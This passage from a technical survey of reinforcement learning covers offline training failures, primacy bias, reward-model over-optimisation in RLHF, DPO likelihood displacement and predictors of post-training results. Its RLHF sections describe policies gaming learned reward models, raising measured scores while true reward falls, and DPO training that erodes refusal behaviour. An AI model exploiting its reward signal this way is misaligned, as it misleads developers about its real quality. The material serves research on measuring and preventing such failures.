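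Further experiments support this explanation. Giving the passive agent the active agent's bootstrap targets barely helped. Training it to match the active agent's estimates for every action, including the ones not taken, closed most of the gap. The passive agent got worse with more updates on the same data and improved when the active agent took more random actions.

The most effective remedy was to let the passive agent play. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own games, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

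Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless strong regularisation or some other constraint prevents it. They tested mainly one family of algorithms, with a store of a million recent steps. Earlier work had good results with 200 million steps from a whole training run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect the size of the dataset explains the difference. In their own tests, a larger store mostly delayed the decline.

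### When visiting a mistake does not correct it

In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this self-correction "corrective feedback" and show that bootstrapping can break it. An agent that tries an overestimated action in a bandit problem observes the action's true reward, but in a longer task the bootstrapped target combines only one observed reward with an estimate of later rewards.

Suppose a door usually leads to a corridor worth 0, but one time in 100 it leads to a room. The room is also worth 0, but the network values it at 1,000. Ignoring discounting, the door's estimated value is then 10. The agent can go through the door many times without correcting this estimate, because the average target is still 10 as long as the room's value is wrong. Only visits to the room can fix the error, and they are 100 times rarer than visits to the door. If the learner used complete returns,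 its target would be 0 on almost every visit to the door.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in small environments where they could calculate the true values. They gave the algorithm every possible transition and varied only how much weight each one received, so poor exploration could not be the cause of any failure. With true values as labels, the error fell most in the states the policy visited most, until training converged. The error in the states the policy visited grew for long periods when the labels were bootstrapped. When the weights matched the current policy, training could settle on wrong values even though the network could represent the right ones. Weights based on all past policies avoided this more often, but the return sometimes dropped sharply after coming close to the best possible.

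They also prove that, in some environments with 2^H states, the number of rounds Q-learning needs on its own data grows at least as fast as (1/γ)^H, if it converges at all. For H = 100, (1/γ)^H is only about 2.7 at γ = 0.99, but about 38,000 at γ = 0.9.

DisCor gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong, so that accurate values can spread backwards from the end of an episode. Its reported final success rate on a set of robot manipulation tasks is 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method.

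### Good data that the network can no longer use

Corrective feedback also requires a network that can still learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents can overfit their first experiences so badly that later data don't help. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, they paused after the first 100 steps and made 100,000 updates on those data before continuing normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

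Many agents keep all their past steps in a replay buffer and sample from it uniformly at random, so they train more often on older steps than on recent ones. If an agent draws one stored step after each new one, then by step 1,000,000 it has drawn the 100th step about nine times on average and the 500,000th only 0.7 times. Making more updates per step increases both numbers proportionally.

With nine updates per step, SAC performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then started a new agent with random parameters and gave it the failed agent's replay buffer. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

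This result is consistent with the failure of passive agents, which also had good data from another agent, because the new agent used the old data only as a starting point and then added its own. Ostrovski and colleagues found that even a modest share of self-generated data helps a great deal.

The remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, using the best settings for each version. SPR and DrQ learn from images.

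| Method and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, simulated control from exact states | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control from images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlap, but resets helped much more when updates were frequent. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. They made little difference on tasks the agent could already learn, apart from a brief drop in performance after each reset. Emptying the replay buffer as well was very harmful, so the benefit comes from forgetting the old parameters rather than the old data.

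### Which way the loop goes

Whether the loop narrows the gap between loss and return depends largely on whether the policy visits the states and actions it misjudges. The policy tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated, so these errors soon appear in the data. Training corrects them if the labels are true outcomes and the network can still change. When an action's value is underestimated, the policy tends to avoid it, and the error doesn't show up in the loss. Bootstrapping weakens the correction when an error originates in a state the policy rarely reaches, and shared parameters can undo it when improving one skill damages another.

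When return stalls, a few experiments can help find the cause. If a new network given the old replay buffer soon overtakes the current one, as it did for Nikishin and colleagues, the problem is in the parameters. Schaul and colleagues suggest training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. If these networks learn quickly, the skills were probably interfering with one another. If the buffer contains almost no examples of the better action, as with arm A, the agent has to explore more.

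## Reward models with low error that produce poor policies

The failures described so far occurred even though the rewards were correct. When the rewards are learned, a reward gap can also arise. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then optimise the policy against its scores. The measured return is the average score, which can rise while the true reward falls.

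### A classification loss on pairs of answers

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model's loss is cross-entropy, with people's choices as the labels. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73%, and the loss is 0.31 if they do. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.61.

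Training a reward model is ordinary supervised learning, and held-out comparisons give a reliable estimate of the loss. But the loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The loss is also an average over the answers in the dataset, which typically come from the base policy, the policy before reinforcement learning.

### An average error of 0.001

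Suppose a reward model is exact except on a group of rare answers, which it scores too high by 1. The base policy gives these answers a total probability of 0.001, so the mean error on the base policy's answers is 0.001. If optimisation leads the policy to produce only the rare answers, the mean error becomes 1.

Suppose also that every ordinary answer has a true reward of 1 and every rare one has a true reward of 0.5, so the reward model scores the rare ones at 1.5. The measured return then rises from about 1 to 1.5, while the true return falls from about 1 to 0.5. An actor exploits its critic in the same way when it finds actions that the critic overestimates.

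The error raises the average classification loss by only 0.00024 nats, because only about 0.2% of pairs compare a rare answer with an ordinary one. With 10,000 held-out comparisons, the sampling error in the average loss would typically be several thousandths of a nat, much larger than this increase.

### When low error limits regret

A low enough error guarantees a good policy if the training data cover every answer. Suppose each answer to a prompt has a probability of at least p in the data, and the mean absolute error is ε. The errors on any two answers then add up to at most ε/p, so the true reward of the highest-scoring answer is at most ε/p below that of the best answer. If p is 0.001, a mean error of 0.0001 limits this gap, called the regret, to 0.1.

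This guarantee is useless for language models because the mean error would have to be smaller than the probability of a single answer. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A reward model with a mean error of ε can also overrate all of a bad policy's answers by 1 if those answers have a total probability below ε in the data.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution that covers everything, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. The paper also shows that similar failures remain possible when training penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy.

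### What a KL penalty prevents

That penalty is usually β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Moving wholly onto answers with a base probability of 0.001 produces a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The policy that maximises the score minus the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(score/β). The table shows the outcome in the example.

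| β | Share of overrated answers | KL divergence (nats) | Measured return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 1.006 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 1.065 | 0.935 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 6.43 | 1.478 | 0.522 |
| 0 | 100% | 6.91 | 1.500 | 0.500 |

A strong penalty keeps the damage small. With a limit of 1 nat, the policy can give the overrated answers at most 22% of its probability. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so moving to equally rare answers that really are excellent would also take 6.9 nats. That is a small change for a language model, only 0.014 nats per token in a 500-token answer.

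The protection from limiting KL divergence also depends on the size of the reward model's errors. Suppose the model overrates one answer in 100 million by 10,000 points, which adds only 0.0001 to its mean error. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time raises its measured return by 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats, and the rest of its answers are no better than before.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true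 reward grow without limit.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they expect real errors not to be independent of true reward, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

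### A penalty that matches the error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty and recommend χ² divergence instead. Let C be the average, over the new policy's answers, of the new probability divided by the base probability. Apart from a constant shift and scale, this is the χ² divergence. A standard inequality then gives

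average overrating under the new policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error under the base policy)

For the policy that uses only the rare answers, C is 1,000 and the mean squared error is 0.001, so the bound is exactly 1, which equals the true overrating. If the rare answers were a thousand times rarer, switching to them would double the KL divergence but multiply C by 1,000. At their original frequency, penalising C with a coefficient of 0.05 would keep their share at 0.6%, compared with 95.7% for a KL penalty with the same coefficient. The penalty on C would restrict rare answers just as much if they were truly better.

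*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared the KL and χ² penalties experimentally. In its RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the true reward, and the policy was trained on a smaller one. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best coefficient for each penalty, training reached 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. The figures are medians over five runs, and the results with KL varied more.

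In longer tasks, it mattered more whether the penalty applied to actions or to the distribution of states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on cost. With a KL penalty on actions, the policy earned a slightly lower true reward than the base policy, because small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. With a penalty on the distribution of states and actions, it improved on the base policy by about a third.

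### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model.

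They optimised against the smaller models with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for PPO

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats. The example's 6.9 nats is well within that range.

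Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores cannot explain the decline by itself. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, then on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising. The errors must therefore have been related to the true reward or had a different distribution.

A KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved but did not increase the gold reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size or amount of data. The loss may therefore help to compare reward models trained on the same kind of data, but it does not show when to stop optimising.

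Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their theoretical model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The 0.001 example helps to explain why. A policy with a budget of K nats can concentrate on answers with a base probability of about e^(−K), but a dataset of M comparisons contains few answers rarer than 1 in M. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

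They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M and 57% for one based on M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they did not test reinforcement learning directly, and they used no human labels.

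In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that in sufficiently complex environments, a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect reward can do worse than one that acts with no information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes, much as stopping near the peak does in the experiments.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

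A reward model can also rank answers correctly but score them so similarly that the policy learns slowly. Suppose answer A is better than answer B and the policy gives each one half the time. If the reward model scores them 0.501 and 0.499, the policy gradient is 500 times smaller than with scores of 1 and 0.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers, is low. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of this variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks most pairs wrongly but gives a high score to one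 good answer.

To test this, they treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward and used it to relabel the preferences in UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of comparisons. They used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the rest to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Five reward models differed in how many of their training prompts had answers from this policy instead of the dataset's original answers. A sixth ranked answers the same way as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together. They normalised all the scores to a common scale.

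| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct rankings, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

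Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, so the exact values mean little.

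Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of the samples, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for it.

Because reward variance depends on the policy's answers, no reward model is best for every policy. A reward model that gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else helps a policy that sometimes gives that answer. A policy that almost never gives it gets nearly equal scores and learns almost nothing. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models with several initial policies and confirmed that the one leading to the highest true reward depended on the policy. The reward model that was least accurate on a public benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. Training with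 it raised its own score the most, but this did not bring a higher true reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability is its base probability times e^(score/β), rescaled. Solving for the score gives β ln(π/π_base) plus a constant for each prompt, where π and π_base are the answer's probabilities under the two policies. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the classification loss becomes

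−ln σ(β × [ln(π/π_base) for the preferred answer − ln(π/π_base) for the other])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.4 and β is 0.1. If training halves the preferred answer's probability to 0.2 and cuts the other's to 0.02, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The total probability of all answers outside this pair rises from 0.2 to 0.78, and the loss is the same whether those answers are good or bad.

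Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and various forms of "Yes" became more likely. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that became more likely were harmless variants such as "yes".

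This happens because similar answers have similar internal representations. Suppose the first number in a word's vector represents disagreement and the second emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). To favour "No" over "Never", the update moves the model's internal state in the direction of their difference, (0, −1). Each word's score is the dot product of its vector and that state, so a step of length 1 leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 1. This multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No" by about 2.7.

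The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for a Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for a Llama model, even though the loss also fell. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the most distinct representations prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers did.

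Displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that it also occurs on test data, so it is not just a result of memorising the training pairs. DPO can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits how win rates judged by GPT-4 rise and then fall under DPO and similar methods. Huang and colleagues propose a version of DPO with a χ² penalty and prove that it can compete with any policy that the data cover well, provided that the network can represent the best policy under their penalty and the scores are bounded.

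### Fresh comparisons and their cost

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that comparisons provide no preference signal about answers that never appear in them. The most direct remedy is to have people compare answers from the current policy. In the earlier example, only about 2 in 1,000 comparisons from the base policy pair a rare answer with an ordinary one. Once the policy gives the rare answers 12.9% of the time, about 225 in 1,000 comparisons of its answers pair the two kinds, and people's choices would soon show that the rare answers are worse.

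Waiting too long removes this benefit. If the policy gives only overrated answers, every new pair compares one overrated answer with another. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so it is the same when both are 1 too high. Developers can avoid this by including answers from the base policy in the comparisons.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of labelling, reward-model training and policy optimisation. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some ways of choosing each round's starting policy, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

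The main drawback is the labelling required. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Focusing on the policy's answers can also make the reward model less accurate on other answers. In Razin and colleagues' table, raising the share of prompts with the policy's answers from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered it on the dataset's answers from 76.2% to 63.0%. At 75%, the reward model had nearly all of the gain and less than a quarter of the loss.

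Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's. This produced better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chat, but reweighting cannot help with answers missing from the old data. Comparing new answers to old prompts can also fall short, because the prompts may differ from those used in reinforcement learning. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) therefore separates the error due to a change of prompts from the error due to a change of policy. If the prompts have changed, people also need to compare answers to the new prompts.

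## Language-model loss as a predictor of results after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces, and a language model's earlier training largely determines which answers those are. Developers want to know how well reinforcement learning will work before they pay for it, and the loss from the earlier training is the easiest predictor to obtain.

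### From next-token prediction to reward

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same task on a much smaller set of good answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

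Pretraining and fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy on the next token. Exposure bias already makes this loss an imperfect guide to the text a model will write. It is an even less direct guide to the final result, because reinforcement learning then changes the model. Reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more common, so the result depends heavily on whether the model already gives a good answer occasionally or almost never.

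A reliable predictor of results after reinforcement learning would save a lot of money. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that companies often assign fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to separate teams, each optimising its own measure. Tuning both stages together is usually too expensive, so the fine-tuning team hands over the model with the best scores and hopes it will also be the best after reinforcement learning.

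### The coverage profile

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this problem through best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. If answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds when at least one of the N is right. Pass@N is the share of prompts on which it succeeds. Earlier studies found that Pass@N strongly indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

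Let π_D(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the training data's distribution, and let π(y | x) be its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y | x)/π(y | x) ≥ N, for a random prompt x and an answer y drawn from π_D

It is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low. A low value is good, despite the name.

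The average log-loss depends on the same ratio. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model, it equals the average of ln(π_D/π), which is the KL divergence between the data and the model. The coverage profile describes the tail of ln(π_D/π), which can get worse while the average improves.

For example, suppose every prompt has one right answer, and the data always give it. An early checkpoint gives the right answer 5% of the time on every prompt. A later checkpoint gives the right answer every time on 80% of the prompts, but on each of the other 20% it does so once in about 22,000 tries.

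| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-loss per answer | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Success with one try | 5% | 80% |
| Success with 100 tries | 99.4% | 80.1% |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0% | 20% |

The later checkpoint has a lower loss and does far better with one try, but it does worse with 100. It also provides almost no learning signal for reinforcement learning. If GRPO generates a group of eight answers per prompt, about a third of the early checkpoint's groups contain a right answer, so every prompt can soon provide a signal. The later checkpoint gets all eight answers right on the easy prompts, and on the hard ones only about one group in 2,750 contains a right answer.

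Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N can work only if the coverage profile is good, and that a good profile is also enough. The theory for methods such as GRPO is less developed, but researchers think these methods also need some form of coverage. The training data must also contain good answers. If 10% of the answers in the data are right and the model fails to cover 1% of all the answers, the resulting loss of success can be ten times as large, or 10%.

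### A coin with an infinite loss

The coverage profile can be good even when the loss is very high. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.01 and on 0 otherwise. The chance that a sample of 100 flips contains no 1s is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The model that best fits such a sample gives 1 a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite. But the model leaves only 1% of the true probability uncovered, however large N is.

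With 1,000 flips, the fitted chance of a 1 is more than half the true chance about 93% of the time. In those cases, the model gives both outcomes more than half their true probability, so the coverage profile is zero even at N = 2.

A neural network never gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, but very rare outcomes can still have a large effect on its loss. If training raises the model's probability of a 1 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.08. The model has improved a lot by this measure, but 100 samples from it will still almost never include a 1.

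### How training for low loss improves coverage

A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. If K is the KL divergence over a whole answer, then for N above e (about 2.7)

Cov_N ≤ K/(ln N − 1)

For the later checkpoint in the table, K is 2, so the bound at N = 100 is 55%, compared with a true value of 20%.

The bound becomes useless for long answers because K adds up over the tokens. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a K of 10. The bound falls below 100% only when N exceeds about 60,000, and it reaches 10% at about 7 × 10⁴³. If only the loss mattered, generating more answers would be impractical for any long problem.

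Chen and colleagues prove that models usually do better than this. Suppose a model gives some of its training answers at most a thousandth of their true probability. Its loss on each of those answers is at least ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, higher than the true distribution's. But if the network can represent the true distribution, the model that minimises the training loss must fit the training data at least as well as that distribution does. It must therefore make up the difference through lower loss on other answers, and with enough data it can make up only a little. So only a small share of answers can be this badly underestimated.

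The argument depends only on how many answers are uncovered. Whether the model makes them a thousand or a trillion times too rare doesn't matter, although it greatly affects the KL divergence. The resulting guarantee doesn't explicitly depend on answer length, and it gets stronger as N grows. As the amount of data increases, coverage can therefore become good long before the loss does, which Chen and colleagues call the coverage principle.

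The proof assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which ordinary gradient descent may not do. In a simplified type of language model, coverage after gradient descent can provably get worse in proportion to answer length. This happens because some prompts produce much larger gradients than others, so no single step size suits them all. Normalising the gradients removes the dependence on length.

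### The graph-reasoning experiment

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured KL divergence, the coverage profile and Pass@N during training. KL divergence fell steadily, but the coverage profile could get worse as training continued. For small N, KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted Pass@N about equally well. For large N, the coverage profile was the better predictor. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was then not the best choice.

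Another experiment varied the length of the problems. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while the final coverage profile did not depend on length. Comparing KL divergences would have made the models look much worse at long problems, although best-of-N still succeeded on them.

This is a single artificial task, so it shows that loss and coverage can move in opposite directions but not how often they do in commercial pretraining. The coverage profile is also hard to use because it requires the true probability of each answer, which nobody knows for ordinary text. (Distillation is an exception, because the teacher model can supply the probabilities.) Chen and colleagues therefore propose a tournament between checkpoints, based on quantities that developers can estimate. In the graph task, the tournament picked checkpoints with a better Pass@N than the checkpoint with the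 lowest KL divergence.

### Better fine-tuning scores, worse final results

Kang and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to real practice. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3 families, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO, and measured its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after each stage.

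Some fine-tuning experiments drew the solutions from one source and varied the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the learning rate. Others kept the training procedure fixed and changed which solutions the model learned from. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning.

One cause was repeated fine-tuning on the same data. Eight passes gave higher accuracy after fine-tuning than two, but visibly lower accuracy after reinforcement learning, despite using four times as much computation. The Mistral model's score after fine-tuning kept rising for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Fine-tuning Qwen3 raised its accuracy substantially at first, but more fine-tuning worsened its results after reinforcement learning.

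The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised accuracy faster than training on random ones, probably because short solutions are closer to what the model already writes. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on the shortest solutions were significantly worse than those trained on random ones.

Some repetition was still useful. With the same amount of computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning, so a rule of never repeating data would also have been wrong.

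### Why held-out loss did better

When Kang and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data, accuracy kept improving, but the loss on held-out solutions rose, eventually sharply, as it had for some image classifiers and robot policies. Here the rising loss was a useful warning, because the overfitted models gained less from reinforcement learning.

Pass@N at a large N was also a good predictor. Compared with accuracy after fine-tuning, the two measures raised R² (the share of variation explained) and the rank correlation with the final result by up to 0.5, roughly doubling them.

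A likely explanation is that held-out loss can show when a model has lost alternative ways of solving a problem. Suppose two methods always work, and each appears in half of the held-out solutions. A model that uses both equally often has a loss of 0.69 nats on the choice of method, while a model that uses one of them 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31. Both models answer all of these problems correctly, so their accuracy is the same. But the second model has almost lost a method that a later problem may require, a harm that entropy collapse can also cause.

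This result supports using loss as a predictor, but only under certain conditions. The loss must be measured on held-out examples, since the training loss would keep falling as the model memorised repeated solutions. The held-out solutions must also be good and represent the methods the model will need. Comparing losses makes most sense between versions of the same model trained on similar data. A model fine-tuned on short solutions might have a high loss on long ones just because its style is different.

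Kang and colleagues suggest ruling out a fine-tuned model if another has both higher accuracy and a lower held-out loss. This rule does not choose between the models when the two measures disagree.

Their findings are compatible with the graph-reasoning experiment. Kang and colleagues found that held-out loss predicts the final result better than accuracy does, while Chen and colleagues found that coverage predicts Pass@N better than KL divergence does. Held-out loss is not always enough, as the two checkpoints in the table show. The later checkpoint has better loss and single-try accuracy, and only repeated sampling reveals the prompts it can no longer solve.

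### Predicting the trained policy from other policies

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the policy that reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, without using a loss as the predictor. It bases the prediction on several copies of one base model, already trained on different rewards.

Like DPO, the method relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with its factor of e^(reward/β). If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the exponents add up:

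ln π_new = ln π_base + α₁ ln(π₁/π_base) + α₂ ln(π₂/π_base) + … + a constant for each prompt

Suppose the base model gives answers A and B half the time each. One trained copy gives A 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and another gives it 40% of the time (odds of 2 to 3). If the new reward is the sum of the two old rewards, the odds multiply to 8 to 3, so the new policy should give A about 73% of the time.

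Hamidieh and colleagues find the weights for an unfamiliar reward by scoring a small set of sample answers with that reward and running a linear regression. The regression's R² on held-out samples shows in advance whether the prediction is likely to work. They call this R² a coverage score, but it is unrelated to the coverage profile.

They checked the predictions by training a policy on each new reward, mostly with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When the new reward combined old ones, the predicted policy achieved most of the gain in reward, and its errors were often no larger than the differences between two reinforcement learning runs. In a mathematics test, the new rewards combined correctness with answer length. The predicted policies were close to the trained ones in both accuracy and length, while each of the two original policies matched on at most one.

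The method can also work for rewards that are not combinations of old ones, because the trained policies vary along fewer dimensions than their rewards do. When Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 models on 20 different rewards, the changes in the models' log-probabilities had about half as many effective dimensions as the rewards.

PoEM can't predict the first reinforcement learning run on a new base model, which is where a prediction from pretraining loss would be most valuable. Its formula is exact only if every existing policy is the best possible one for its reward, and the program adds a further approximation by applying the formula one token at a time. The formula still helps to explain why coverage matters, because the new probability is a multiple of the base probability. An answer that the base model gives once in a billion tries needs a reward advantage of about 21β to become as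 likely as a common one.

### The dispute over perplexity

The usefulness of pretraining loss as a predictor became a policy question in late 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, endorsed the idea.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so log-perplexity is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by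 about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast.

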